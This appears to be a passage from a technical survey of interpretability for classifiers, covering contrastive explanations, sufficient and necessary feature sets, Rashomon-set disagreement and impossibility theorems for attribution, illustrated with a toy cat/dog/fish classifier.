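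Features that are either present or absent complicate removal tests, even when the features are independent. Suppose whiskers are visible in 80% of cat photographs and 35% of dog photographs. Seeing them has a weight of log(0.80/0.35) = 0.83 in favour of cat, and not seeing them has a weight of log(0.20/0.65) = −1.18. The coefficient of 2 in the margin is the difference between these weights. Setting whiskers to 0 removes 0.83 of evidence for cat and adds 1.18 of evidence for dog, so the whisker effect measured in a removal test is the sum of the two.

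### Ruling out classes in groups

For a classifier with many classes, "everything except the predicted class" is an awkward rival. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of explaining the evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. Their procedure rules out classes in stages:

1. From the classes still in play, choose a group that contains the predicted class. The others are the ones to rule out.
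2. Show the prior log odds of the chosen group against the others, and the weight of evidence that each feature, or set of related features, provides for it.
3. Repeat within the chosen group until only the predicted class remains.

For a diagnosis of flu, the procedure might first compare viral diseases with bacterial ones, then flu with the other viral diseases. If the classes have no natural grouping, the procedure searches for a group that the evidence strongly supports, with a penalty that favours discarding about half the remaining classes at each step. A thousand classes then take about ten steps.

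In the toy classifier, one can first compare cat and dog together with fish, and then cat with dog. The toy classifier doesn't specify how common each feature is in each class, so exact weights of evidence are unavailable, but removal gives the corresponding changes in log odds:

| Feature removed from the full input | Fall in log odds of cat or dog against fish | Fall in log odds of cat against dog |
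|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 2 |
| Collar | 0.19 | −1 |

Fur distinguishes a furry animal from a fish, and whiskers then identify the animal as a cat. A single list of scores for "cat" would have to combine these two comparisons.

The earlier paper *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. In one example, the strongest evidence for "9 or 4" over "3 or 7" came from parts of the image that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7.

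The main practical difficulty is that the method needs the probability of the features given the class, and most classifiers compute only the probability of the class given the features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the former by fitting a second model to the classifier's predictions, so any error in the second model affects the explanation. They found that the estimates improved with more samples, but they tested this on a classifier of the same type as the second model, which is the easy case. They also acknowledge that these probabilities are difficult to estimate for images.

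They had ten machine-learning practitioners use the method to examine a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten correctly answered questions about why the classifier had ruled out certain categories. Seven also struggled with prior class probabilities in the tutorial, and most participants ended up ignoring or misusing them. This matters because the prior can decide a label, as it did for the cats and dogs above.

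### Why the map for a single class is ambiguous

Lerma and Lucas added the same quantity to every logit, which changed the heatmaps without changing any probabilities. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that heatmaps can vary even more freely than this suggests. They work with HiResCAM, which produces a grid of scores for each class. In the networks they consider, which end in a linear layer without biases, each class's scores add up to its logit.

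Adding the same grid M to every class's grid changes every logit by the sum of M's cells, so softmax gives the same probabilities as before. Specifying a shift shared by all classes takes one number for the logits but one number per cell for the grids, or 49 for a 7 by 7 grid.

The toy classifier's three features can represent the cells of a grid. For the full input, the scores for fur, whiskers and collar are (4, 2, 0) for cat, (4, 0, 1) for dog and (0, 0, 0) for fish, with the fish bias kept separate. Adding M = (−4, 0, 3) to each class's scores gives (0, 2, 3) for cat, (0, 0, 4) for dog and (−4, 0, 3) for fish. The collar is now the top feature for cat and fur scores 0, but the probability of cat is still 0.73.

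Setpal and Liu remove this freedom by subtracting one class's grid from another's. If A_k is the grid for class k, the ContrastiveCAM for class k against class j is

C(k, j) = A_k − A_j.

Since M appears in both grids, it cancels. In the toy example, cat minus dog is (0, 2, −1) both before and after the change. These differences are also enough to recover the probability:

P(k) = 1 / Σ exp(−sum of the cells of C(k, j)), summed over all classes j, including k itself.

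A cell that is zero in all the contrastive grids for class k contributes nothing to the probability of k. This guarantee applies to cells in the network's last convolutional layer. Each of those cells can draw on a large part of the image, so the pixels underneath a zero cell may still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells.

A two-class classifier with a single logit uses the sigmoid function to turn that logit into the probability of one of the classes. The logit is already the log odds of one class against the other, and adding a constant to it changes the probability. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) argues from this that explaining one logit of a two-class softmax model is inconsistent, because explaining a sigmoid model for the same task would automatically compare the two classes.

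The theorem shows that many maps are compatible with the same probabilities, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes single-class maps badly misleading. The ambiguity matters to Setpal and Liu because they want to train networks to ignore the background. A network could satisfy a penalty on background scores in ordinary maps by shifting all the maps together, without changing its predictions. In their motivating example, the training pictures show waterbirds by water and landbirds on land. A standard network scored 98% on pictures like these and 41% when the backgrounds were swapped. Penalising the contrastive maps instead made networks more robust to such changes across several datasets.

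### Subtracting the rivals

Researchers had built contrastive heatmaps before. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted methods that answer "Why P?" to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" without altering the image. Wang and Wang compare three ways to do the subtraction. Mean contrast subtracts the average score over all the rivals, and max contrast subtracts the score for the strongest rival. Their own weighted contrast subtracts

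Σ α_s × (score for class s), where α_s = e^(y_s) / Σ e^(y_k),

with both sums running over the rivals. Here y_s is the logit of class s, so each rival counts in proportion to its probability. For the toy input, dog gets 99% of the weight and fish gets 1%.

| Method | Fur | Whiskers | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 2 | −1 |
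| Weighted contrast | 0.04 | 2 | −0.99 |

The weighted version is equivalent to working back from the softmax output. The derivative of the probability of class t is

∇P(t) = P(t) × (1 − P(t)) × (∇y_t − Σ α_s ∇y_s),

and the expression in the last bracket is the weighted contrast of the logit derivatives. The factor in front is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking. One can therefore obtain a weighted comparison with all the rivals from a single backward pass.

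Wang and Wang tested this on networks that distinguish similar things, such as species of bird. They chose images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as evidence against that class, and blurred the rest. If the heatmap is right, this should lower the class's probability relative to the top class's. Keeping the regions marked by ordinary Grad-CAM instead raised the class's average share of the two classes' combined probability from 0.290 to 0.418, while keeping those marked by the weighted version lowered it to 0.137.

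*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* obtained similar results with its own network, but notes that the weighted map should do better than a map of the logit because the test measures probability, which is what the weighted map explains. The advantage also largely depends on the top two classes having similar probabilities. For images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping only the positive regions gave the top class a share of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. On vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, most of the Grad-CAM maps were meaningless, weighted or not. A method based on the network's attention weights worked better.

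Wang and Wang concede that maps of the logit are better at locating the object. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, combine the two tasks. One of their pictures received probabilities of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", and Grad-CAM produced almost identical heatmaps for both. Contrasting the classes highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe". (Similar heatmaps can also come from a method that barely responds to the class, which is a separate problem.)

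Their method first finds which classes the network tends to confuse. It records the top labels for each training image, treats each list as a short document with the labels as its words, and groups labels that often occur together. Most groups contain things that look alike, such as hares and rabbits, while others contain things that appear together, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard.

For a new image, the method first compares the groups, then the classes within each group. For one picture, one group contained "cello" and "violin", and the other contained two kinds of guitar and a banjo. The first comparison located the two instruments, one on the right of the picture and one on the left. The second highlighted the large bottom of the instrument for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin". Comparing "cello" with all four other classes at once would have mixed the features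 that separate the groups with those that separate "cello" from "violin".

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) explain margins in terms of concepts instead of pixels. For a given class, they extract ten concepts, which are recurring patterns of activity in a late layer of ResNet50. They then use Integrated Gradients to attribute the margin between that class and a rival to these concepts. Each concept's score splits into its effect on the predicted class's logit and its effect on the rival's.

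Like fur in the toy classifier, several concepts that strongly raised the "beagle" logit also raised the "English foxhound" logit, so their effects partly cancelled when the two classes were compared. One concept from the beagle set favoured the foxhound overall. More of the same concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

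Across 202 pairs of classes, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts from the network's activity and measured the change in the margin. Removing concepts chosen by contrastive score moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random ones, and also more than removing concepts chosen by their general importance to the class, especially for concepts that favoured the rival. Visser and colleagues warn that the ten concepts reproduce the network's activity imperfectly, so the ranking and direction of the scores are more reliable than their size.

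### Removing the words that favour other classes

If the label reports a comparison, it should be affected by removing support for rival classes as well as for the predicted class. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, tested something close to this on AG News, a collection of short news items categorized as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The language model DeepSeek-R1 classified 7,458 of them. Patil then removed words that supported a category, words that contradicted it, or random words, and ran the model again.

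| Words removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.8537 |
| Supporting | 0.8475 |
| Contradicting | 0.8768 |

Compared with random removal, removing the supporting words turned 276 correct answers into wrong ones and 230 wrong answers into correct ones. Removing the contradicting words corrected 270 answers and made 98 correct answers wrong. The words that counted against a category therefore had the larger effect. Removing them raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, while removing the supporting words lowered it by 0.6. Accuracy without the supporting words was also almost the same as the model's 84.7% on the intact articles.

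The result fits the comparison view, but it is weak evidence about what DeepSeek-R1 used. Patil chose the words with a separate linear classifier, which scores each word by multiplying its frequency-based weight by a coefficient for the category. "Supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the category that this classifier predicted, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's answer. When the two disagree and the classifier is right, deleting the words that contradict its prediction edits the article towards the right answer. Accuracy could then rise because the classifier's prediction determined which words were deleted. Patil describes the words as an external baseline and does not claim that they reveal the language model's internal reasoning.

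A more direct test would select words by their effect on DeepSeek-R1's own margin and measure how that margin changes. Accuracy is a poor substitute for the margin because it depends on the true category.

### The choice of rival

The most obvious objection to the comparison view is that the explanation depends on the rival class. Fur has no effect on the choice between cat and dog but is the top feature in the choice between cat and fish. A model with 1,000 classes has 999 margins for each label, one per rival, so someone who wants a particular feature to look important can search for a rival that makes it look important. Researchers also disagree about which rival to use. Xie and colleagues list five choices from earlier work: all other classes together, any other class, the runner-up, a class the user picks, and the prediction of a smaller model.

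One reply is that the question was incomplete. Philosophers such as Peter Lipton have argued that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", and a doctor who asks why the diagnosis was flu may want to know why it wasn't a cold. The answer should depend on the rival class, so the user can choose which one to compare. Le and colleagues go further and show the evidence for and against every class. In their experiments, people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence for all three prices, but not the model's prediction, made better decisions than those who saw the prediction and the evidence for it. They also relied less on the model when it was wrong, though they were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right. This supports using contrastive evidence to help people make decisions, but doesn't establish which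 comparison best explains the model's label.

Another reply is to weight each rival class by the probability the model assigns it, as weighted contrast does. This prevents anyone from picking a convenient rival, but improbable rivals then have almost no effect on the explanation. In the toy example, fur scores only 0.04 because fish has 1% of the weight, so the explanation leaves out the main reason the picture wasn't labelled "fish". Ruling out classes in groups preserves that reason, but someone has to choose the groups.

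There is also less freedom in the choice than the number of rivals suggests. For scores that subtract, the comparisons have to fit together:

(cat over fish) = (cat over dog) + (dog over fish).

For fur this is 4 = 0 + 4, for whiskers 2 = 2 + 0, and for the collar 0 = −1 + 1. The scores of the predicted class against each rival determine the scores between any two rivals. Choosing a rival selects one column of a fixed table without changing its numbers.

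Removing features can change which class is the runner-up. On the full toy input the runner-up is dog, but removing the fur and collar leaves logits of 2 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.5 for fish, which makes fish the runner-up. An explanation that includes only the original runner-up can therefore omit the class that later becomes the predicted label, as fish does on the blank input.

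## The view that the label guarantees only a sufficient set of features

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic don't need to choose a rival class. They look for a sufficient set of features, meaning one whose values guarantee that the predicted class beats every other class, whatever values the remaining features take. Every label has at least one such set, because fixing the entire input also fixes the output. On this view, one can infer with certainty from a label only that a sufficient set exists.

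In the toy classifier, whiskers alone guarantee "cat", even though fur contributes most to the cat logit. Fur adds the same amount to cat and dog, and the collar adds only 1 to dog, so the 2 points from whiskers always keep cat ahead of dog. They also keep cat ahead of fish, which stays at 0.5. Fur and the collar together are not sufficient, because the same animal without whiskers gets the label "dog".

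### Two kinds of minimal set

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set of features, so dropping any feature from it removes the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed, with the others held fixed, to produce a different label.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the first kind of set in 2018 as PI-explanations. The name comes from prime implicants, which in logic are conditions that guarantee that a formula is true and contain nothing redundant. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) calls PI-explanations sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations necessary reasons.

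Darwiche gives the example of Lara, a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A decision tree classifies her as having a disease. Diabetes and overweight together guarantee this result, and so do diabetes and blood type A, so each pair is an abductive explanation. Her diabetes status alone is a contrastive explanation, because changing it alters the result. Her weight and blood type together are another, because changing both can alter it.

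A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to its features will change the label. If Lara were underweight with blood type O, the label would be "no", but if she were underweight with type AB, it would still be "yes". Darwiche also describes a more informative kind of explanation that uses ranges of values. Instead of blood type A, it lists "A or B", which together with diabetes is enough to guarantee the label. When a contrastive explanation uses ranges, every change that takes the features outside the stated ranges changes the label.

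Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If a pair shared none, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the label while the whole sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts that set's guarantee. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues showed in 2020 that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Lara's first contrastive explanation contains only diabetes, and her second contains weight and blood type, so her two abductive explanations are diabetes with weight and diabetes with blood type. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the same duality to finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it.

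A sufficient set can include absent features, so a label can have one even when no feature's presence supports it. The toy classifier gives the label "fish" only when fur, whiskers and collar are all missing. The blank input therefore has one abductive explanation, consisting of all three absences. It has three contrastive explanations, one for each feature, because adding any one of them changes the label.

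### Freeing features one at a time

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* sets out the standard way to find an abductive explanation:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value, along with any features that are already free.
3. Look for a counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with the original on the fixed features but gets a different label.
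4. If there is none, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features.

For the full toy input, the steps are as follows:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | Whiskers, collar | None | Fur stays free |
| Whiskers | Collar | Collar only, which gets "dog" | Whiskers become fixed again |
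| Collar | Whiskers | None | Collar stays free |

Only whiskers remain. One pass through the features is enough, because if a set doesn't guarantee the label, none of its subsets does either. A feature that had to stay fixed when its turn came therefore can't become unnecessary later.

The order in which features are freed can affect which explanation is found. For Lara, freeing weight first leaves diabetes and blood type, while freeing blood type first leaves diabetes and weight. The toy input has only one abductive explanation, so every order gives the same result.

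With three features that are each present or absent, one can check all eight inputs by hand. For larger models, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* translates the classifier into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any input with the fixed values gets a different label. If the solver proves that none does, the fixed values guarantee the label. The proof covers every value the other features could take, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a neutral replacement value, as a removal test does.

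### Features that can replace each other

In the altered toy classifier, either fur or whiskers alone gives cat its full logit of 6, so removing one feature at a time gives no credit to either. The logical approach finds both, because each alone guarantees the label "cat". The only contrastive explanation contains both features.

Deleting features cumulatively doesn't fully solve this problem. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when two features play the same role, whichever is deleted first will look useless. The second then gets all the credit.

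Cuartas Granada and colleagues score each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. In the altered classifier, fur and whiskers score 1/2 each. In the original one, whiskers score 1 and fur scores 0. For Lara, diabetes scores 1, while weight and blood type score 1/2 each. Each explanation counts equally, even if one contains many more features than another.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for substitutes in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid and blacked out all but a few patches. A set of patches counted as sufficient if the network VGG still gave the predicted class at least 90% of its original probability. They couldn't try every combination, so they used a beam search, which builds several sets in parallel and keeps those with the highest scores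 at each step.

About 80% of the pictures had a sufficient set of 10 patches (a fifth of the area) or fewer. Ten patches chosen with the heatmap methods Grad-CAM or I-GOS were sufficient for only about 50%.

The widest search found two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common in 18% of pictures, or 31% if the sets could share one patch. The paper also gives averages of about two and five sets per picture, which don't fit these percentages, but a later paper by the same team repeats the second figure as about 30%. The search could have missed some sets, so more pictures may have two or more. But the test tried only one replacement for the other patches, and these sets don't guarantee the label for everything those patches could contain.

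That later paper, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), describes pictures in which a small patch was enough to identify the object, yet removing the patch did not reduce the network's confidence. It also found that features that substitute for each other can be hard to separate inside a network. When the team tried to extract concepts from a bird classifier, one feature in effect represented "A or B", because it focused on the red spot on the heads of male downy woodpeckers and on a different area in females, which lack the spot.

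Shitole and colleagues display several sufficient sets in a structured attention graph. The top of the graph shows three sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each arrow represents removing one patch and points to the smaller set, shown with its probability. The graph stops branching once the probability falls below 40%.

In a test of these graphs, 60 students predicted which of two partly covered versions of a picture would get the higher score for the original class. Students who saw the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. Those who saw heatmaps from I-GOS or Grad-CAM got 5.4 and 5.3, little better than guessing. The test suited the graphs, since it used pictures with several sufficient sets and the graphs show how the network scores partly covered pictures. But a further group saw only the sufficient sets, without the smaller sets below them that show what happens when some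 patches are missing, and did significantly worse than those who saw the whole graph.

### Keeping features and removing them

Strict sufficiency makes no distinction between a set that preserves the label in 99% of cases and one that preserves it in half of them. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, therefore measure both properties as probabilities. For a condition c, such as "has fur", and a label y,

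sufficiency = P(label is y | c holds), and necessity = P(c holds | label is y).

They compare these to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the label from the condition. The probabilities depend on which inputs one considers. For the four toy inputs with a collar, all equally likely, they are:

| Condition | Original classifier: sufficiency, necessity | Altered classifier: sufficiency, necessity |
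|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0.67 |
| Whiskers | 1, 1 | 1, 0.67 |
| Fur or whiskers | 0.67, 1 | 1, 1 |

Fur doesn't help predict the label in the original classifier, since half of these inputs are labeled "cat" whether or not they have fur. In the altered classifier, fur and whiskers are each sufficient for the label, but neither is present in every input labeled "cat".

Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, searches for conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, and leaves out any condition if a simpler one also reaches it. It then reports the conditions' combined necessity, which is how often at least one of them holds when the model gives the label. For the altered classifier, it would list fur and whiskers separately, with a combined necessity of 1. For 100 applicants in German credit data, all of LENS's conditions reached a threshold of 0.9. Anchors, an earlier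 method that gives a single if-then rule, fell below 0.9 for 14 of them.

This definition also clarifies what Shapley values measure. They are computed from the average prediction with some features fixed, which Watson and colleagues show is the sufficiency of those features. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding it to a set of other features increases that set's sufficiency. Because this is an average over many sets, it doesn't show which of them are sufficient.

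*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties using the model's average output when some features are replaced with values drawn from a reference distribution. A set of features is sufficient if keeping it and replacing the rest leaves the output almost unchanged. It is necessary if replacing it and keeping the rest brings the output close to the average when all features are replaced.

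With the blank as the reference in the original toy classifier, whiskers pass both tests. Keeping only whiskers gives a cat probability of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for the full input. Removing only whiskers gives 0.27, the same as the blank. Fur fails both tests, since keeping only fur gives 0.49 and removing only fur gives 0.63.

Sufficient and necessary sets can be very different on real images. The paper tested a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. In its examples, the sufficient sets marked one or two bleeds but never all of them, because one bleed can be enough for a positive result. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed, because any bleed left untouched would still have produced a positive result.

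For a classifier that detects smiles, the sufficient set was the mouth. When the researchers fixed the rest of the face and had a generative model redraw the mouth, the model consistently drew another smile, because the dimples and eyes were still those of a smiling face. The necessary set therefore also included the dimples and eyes. In tests on 20 brain scans and 100 faces, Integrated Gradients and three other popular attribution methods often found sufficient sets but didn't find necessary ones. The comparison favours the paper's own method, which optimises directly for sufficiency and necessity, but it shows that a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

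An example from Watson and colleagues shows that the difference isn't always due to substitutes. Their sentiment classifier gave the shortened review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" a negative label. Either "choose" or "even" alone was enough to keep the label negative when a placeholder replaced every other word. But replacing only "choose" made the label positive, although "even" was still there. The other words could outweigh "even", so it was sufficient among placeholders but not in every context.

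### Beating every rival, and by how much

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for prime implicants among a network's concepts instead of its pixels. By a concept they mean whatever information activates a unit in the layer just before the final one. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activities, so they can check sufficiency with simple arithmetic. For a set S and a rival class k, the worst-case margin is

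Γ_k(S) = δ_k + Σ x_q Δ_qk (over q in S) + Σ min(0, Δ_qk) (over q not in S).

Here x_q is the activity of concept q, between 0 and 1, Δ_qk is the concept's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival class k, and δ_k is the difference between the two classes' biases. S is sufficient if the margin stays positive for every rival even when the concepts outside S take the values that favor that rival most.

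The same formula applies to the toy classifier. Fixing only whiskers gives worst-case margins of 2 − 1 = 1 over dog, because the collar may be present, and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 over fish. Fixing only fur gives a worst-case margin of −1 over dog, so fur alone is not sufficient.

In a network that classified pictures as cats, dogs or birds, the sufficient sets were large. The search rule that produced the smallest sets kept an average of 354 of the 512 concepts and took about a third of a second per picture. Removing concepts in an arbitrary order took 5 milliseconds and kept 434. *VisionLogic*, which sets all unselected features to zero, needs a median of one feature to reproduce a label in the network ResNet-50 and seven in Swin-T. These sizes aren't directly comparable because the networks and tasks differ. The guarantees also differ, because features set to zero can do much less to favor another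 label than features at their worst possible values.

Hoarau and colleagues then use ordinary attribution methods to make heatmaps of where the selected concepts appear in the image. The guarantee doesn't extend to these heatmaps, because keeping the highlighted pixels doesn't necessarily keep the concepts' values the same. The method also requires bounded activations, while many modern networks use units with no upper limit. One remedy is to estimate the limits from sample images, but this makes the guarantee statistical.

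An explanation that must rule out every other class at once can omit features that rule out only one of them. Darwiche solves this by merging classes. Suppose a bank's classifier can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline the application, and an applicant who got a small loan wants a large one. After merging "small loan" with "declined", any change that alters the label must lead to a large loan. Similarly, merging "cat" with "dog" helps explain why the toy input isn't a fish. Fur, whiskers and the collar are then each sufficient on their own, because each rules out "fish".

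A sufficient set also guarantees very little about the model's confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* measures the lowest confidence the model can have while the features in the set stay fixed. On Spambase, an email dataset, predictions for one of the two classes had an average confidence of 0.92, but their abductive explanations guaranteed only 0.52. Requiring each explanation to guarantee at least 75% of the original log odds raised the guaranteed confidence to 0.89 and the average explanation size from 13 to 19 of the 57 features.

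A stronger guarantee doesn't always need more features. In up to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the method found a different set of the same size that guaranteed higher confidence. The first abductive explanation a search finds may therefore be a poor guide to how secure the prediction is.

In the toy classifier, fur is irrelevant to whether the label is "cat", but it affects the model's confidence. Whiskers alone guarantee a cat probability of only 0.63, the value when the animal has a collar but no fur. Guaranteeing at least 0.7 requires fixing both whiskers and fur.

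### Computing cost and unrealistic inputs

Exact guarantees can require a lot of computation. The algorithm that frees features one at a time needs only one check per feature, but each check may require a difficult search. Finding the smallest set is harder, and LENS checks every subset of features, which is impractical for images. For emails, Watson and colleagues reduced the problem to about ten components, such as the sender and the subject line. This makes the search feasible, but the explanation can no longer identify individual words within a component.

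Another option is to convert the whole classifier into logic in advance. Darwiche describes this for a Naive Bayes classifier that predicts pregnancy from three tests. The classifier starts from a probability of 0.87, but any starting value between 0.684 and 0.970 would lead to the same decisions. Many partial sets of test results therefore lead to the same decisions about the remaining tests, and the conversion can merge them. Once the formulas are in a suitable form, one can find the complete reason for a label in time proportional to the formulas' size, and then derive the sufficient sets from it. The conversion is the difficult part for large networks.

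Another objection is that the guarantee covers inputs that never occur. Darwiche describes a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel images. For one image, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the label "zero", so the network gives that label to every image where those pixels are white, including images that look nothing like a zero. This is true of the network, but it doesn't describe how zeros usually differ from ones.

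In other cases, allowing more inputs makes the explanations larger, because they have to exclude more counterexamples. Cuartas Granada and colleagues discuss an automaton that rejects the word "ceccd". The "e" alone guarantees rejection if each of the other letters can be replaced only by another single letter. If they can be replaced by strings of any length, the guarantee also requires the "c" after the "e". Some of the 354 concepts in *OPTIMUS-Prime* may similarly be needed only to rule out combinations that no photograph produces.

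Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs would make these explanations smaller, but it can bring in features that the model doesn't use to separate the classes. Suppose every furry animal in a photo collection has visible whiskers. Within that collection, fur guarantees the label "cat", even though it adds equally to the cat and dog logits. This helps predict the labels of other photos in the collection, but one has to consider an animal with fur and no whiskers to find out that the model relies on whiskers to tell cats from dogs, even if no such photo exists.

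## The view that the label does not settle which features were used

If fur and whiskers always appear together in a photo collection, a classifier that checks only for fur will label each photo the same way as one that checks only for whiskers. Sceptics conclude that a label alone doesn't determine which features a model used. They also argue that attributions, which people use to identify those features, can be misleading. An attribution can satisfy all the rules of its method without showing how the model behaves near the input, and it can assign importance to a feature that the model needs but that carries no information about the class.

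### Models that agree on the label

Models that perform about equally well on the same data form a Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models make the same decision about an input but base it on different features.

Thackshanaramana measured how often attributions suggest that models give an input the same label but use different features. For each of 24 tabular datasets, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and one linear model, logistic regression. All five models gave the same label to about 68% of the test inputs, and for each of these inputs, SHAP values were used to rank the features for every model. The correlation between two models' rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. In 76.8% of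 pairs, the models disagreed about at least one of the top three features.

In one example, logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree-based model, made the same predictions about the incomes of 200 people. Explanations of XGBoost's predictions consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while those for logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex among the top features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost.

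The tree-based models agreed with each other more (an average correlation of 0.68) than they did with logistic regression (0.42). Thackshanaramana has a theorem to explain this. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is its weight times its distance from the average,

φ_j = w_j × (x_j − average of x_j),

so it doesn't depend on any other feature. Trees can represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a score is education times experience, with the two unrelated and each measured from its average. Someone one unit above average on both gets a score of 1, and SHAP credits each feature with 1/2. Someone one unit below average on both also gets a score of 1, and each feature again gets 1/2. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value changes sign when the feature goes from above average to below it, so no linear model can match both explanations. According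 to the theorem, if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree and linear models will agree less on average than tree models agree with each other, however much data there is.

SHAP values depend only on a model's scores and the data over which SHAP averages them. Two models with identical scores for every input would therefore have identical SHAP values. The models in this study shared labels on some inputs, but their scores could still differ. This is enough to support the sceptical argument, which concerns what one can infer from the label rather than from the scores.

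The size of the effect is less certain. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap. A check on five datasets with LIME found a gap in average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP, although LIME's own linear approximations may hide some differences. Neural networks don't fit the theory well. Pairs of networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for pairs of tree models in the same experiment. Thackshanaramana suggests that different training runs reach different solutions, but acknowledges this as a limitation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* also warns that different attributions aren't conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

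One reply is that an explanation is supposed to describe a particular model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should match whenever the models' internal mechanisms match, so differences between explanations can help people choose between models with similar predictions. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know why a bank's model rejected their loan, because only that model made the decision. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to learn from the model why people default on loans. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

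That paper's solution is to fix a list of concepts before training and make every model compute its output from them. Different training runs still produce different models, but they all use the same concepts and the same definition of an absent concept. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes another approach, which is to treat a feature's importance as a range over all the models that perform well.

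### Correct attributions and nearby behaviour

Knowing the model doesn't guarantee that an attribution will answer the question people ask. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, which can be one reference input or many.
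- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

If the model has only one feature, completeness determines the attribution. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes elsewhere.

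| Model f(x) | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x² − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these models have an attribution of 1, but at the input one is rising, one is level and one is falling. The model x² − x has an attribution of 0, although a small increase in the feature would raise its output. These attributions give the exact effect of changing the feature from 1 to 0, which is what a removal test would measure, but they don't show the effect of a small increase.

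The theorem extends this to models with many features, provided the class of possible models is rich enough and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input. The class is rich enough if, for any behaviour near the input that someone wants to test for, it includes every model that behaves this way nearby and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that reasonably complex neural networks meet these conditions. One can then fix any behaviour near the input and adjust the function further away until the attribution reaches any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have the same attribution.

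By "no better than random guessing", Bilodeau and colleagues mean something precise. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model in the class, and q the lowest for any falling model. For every decision rule that uses only the attribution,

p + q ≤ 1.

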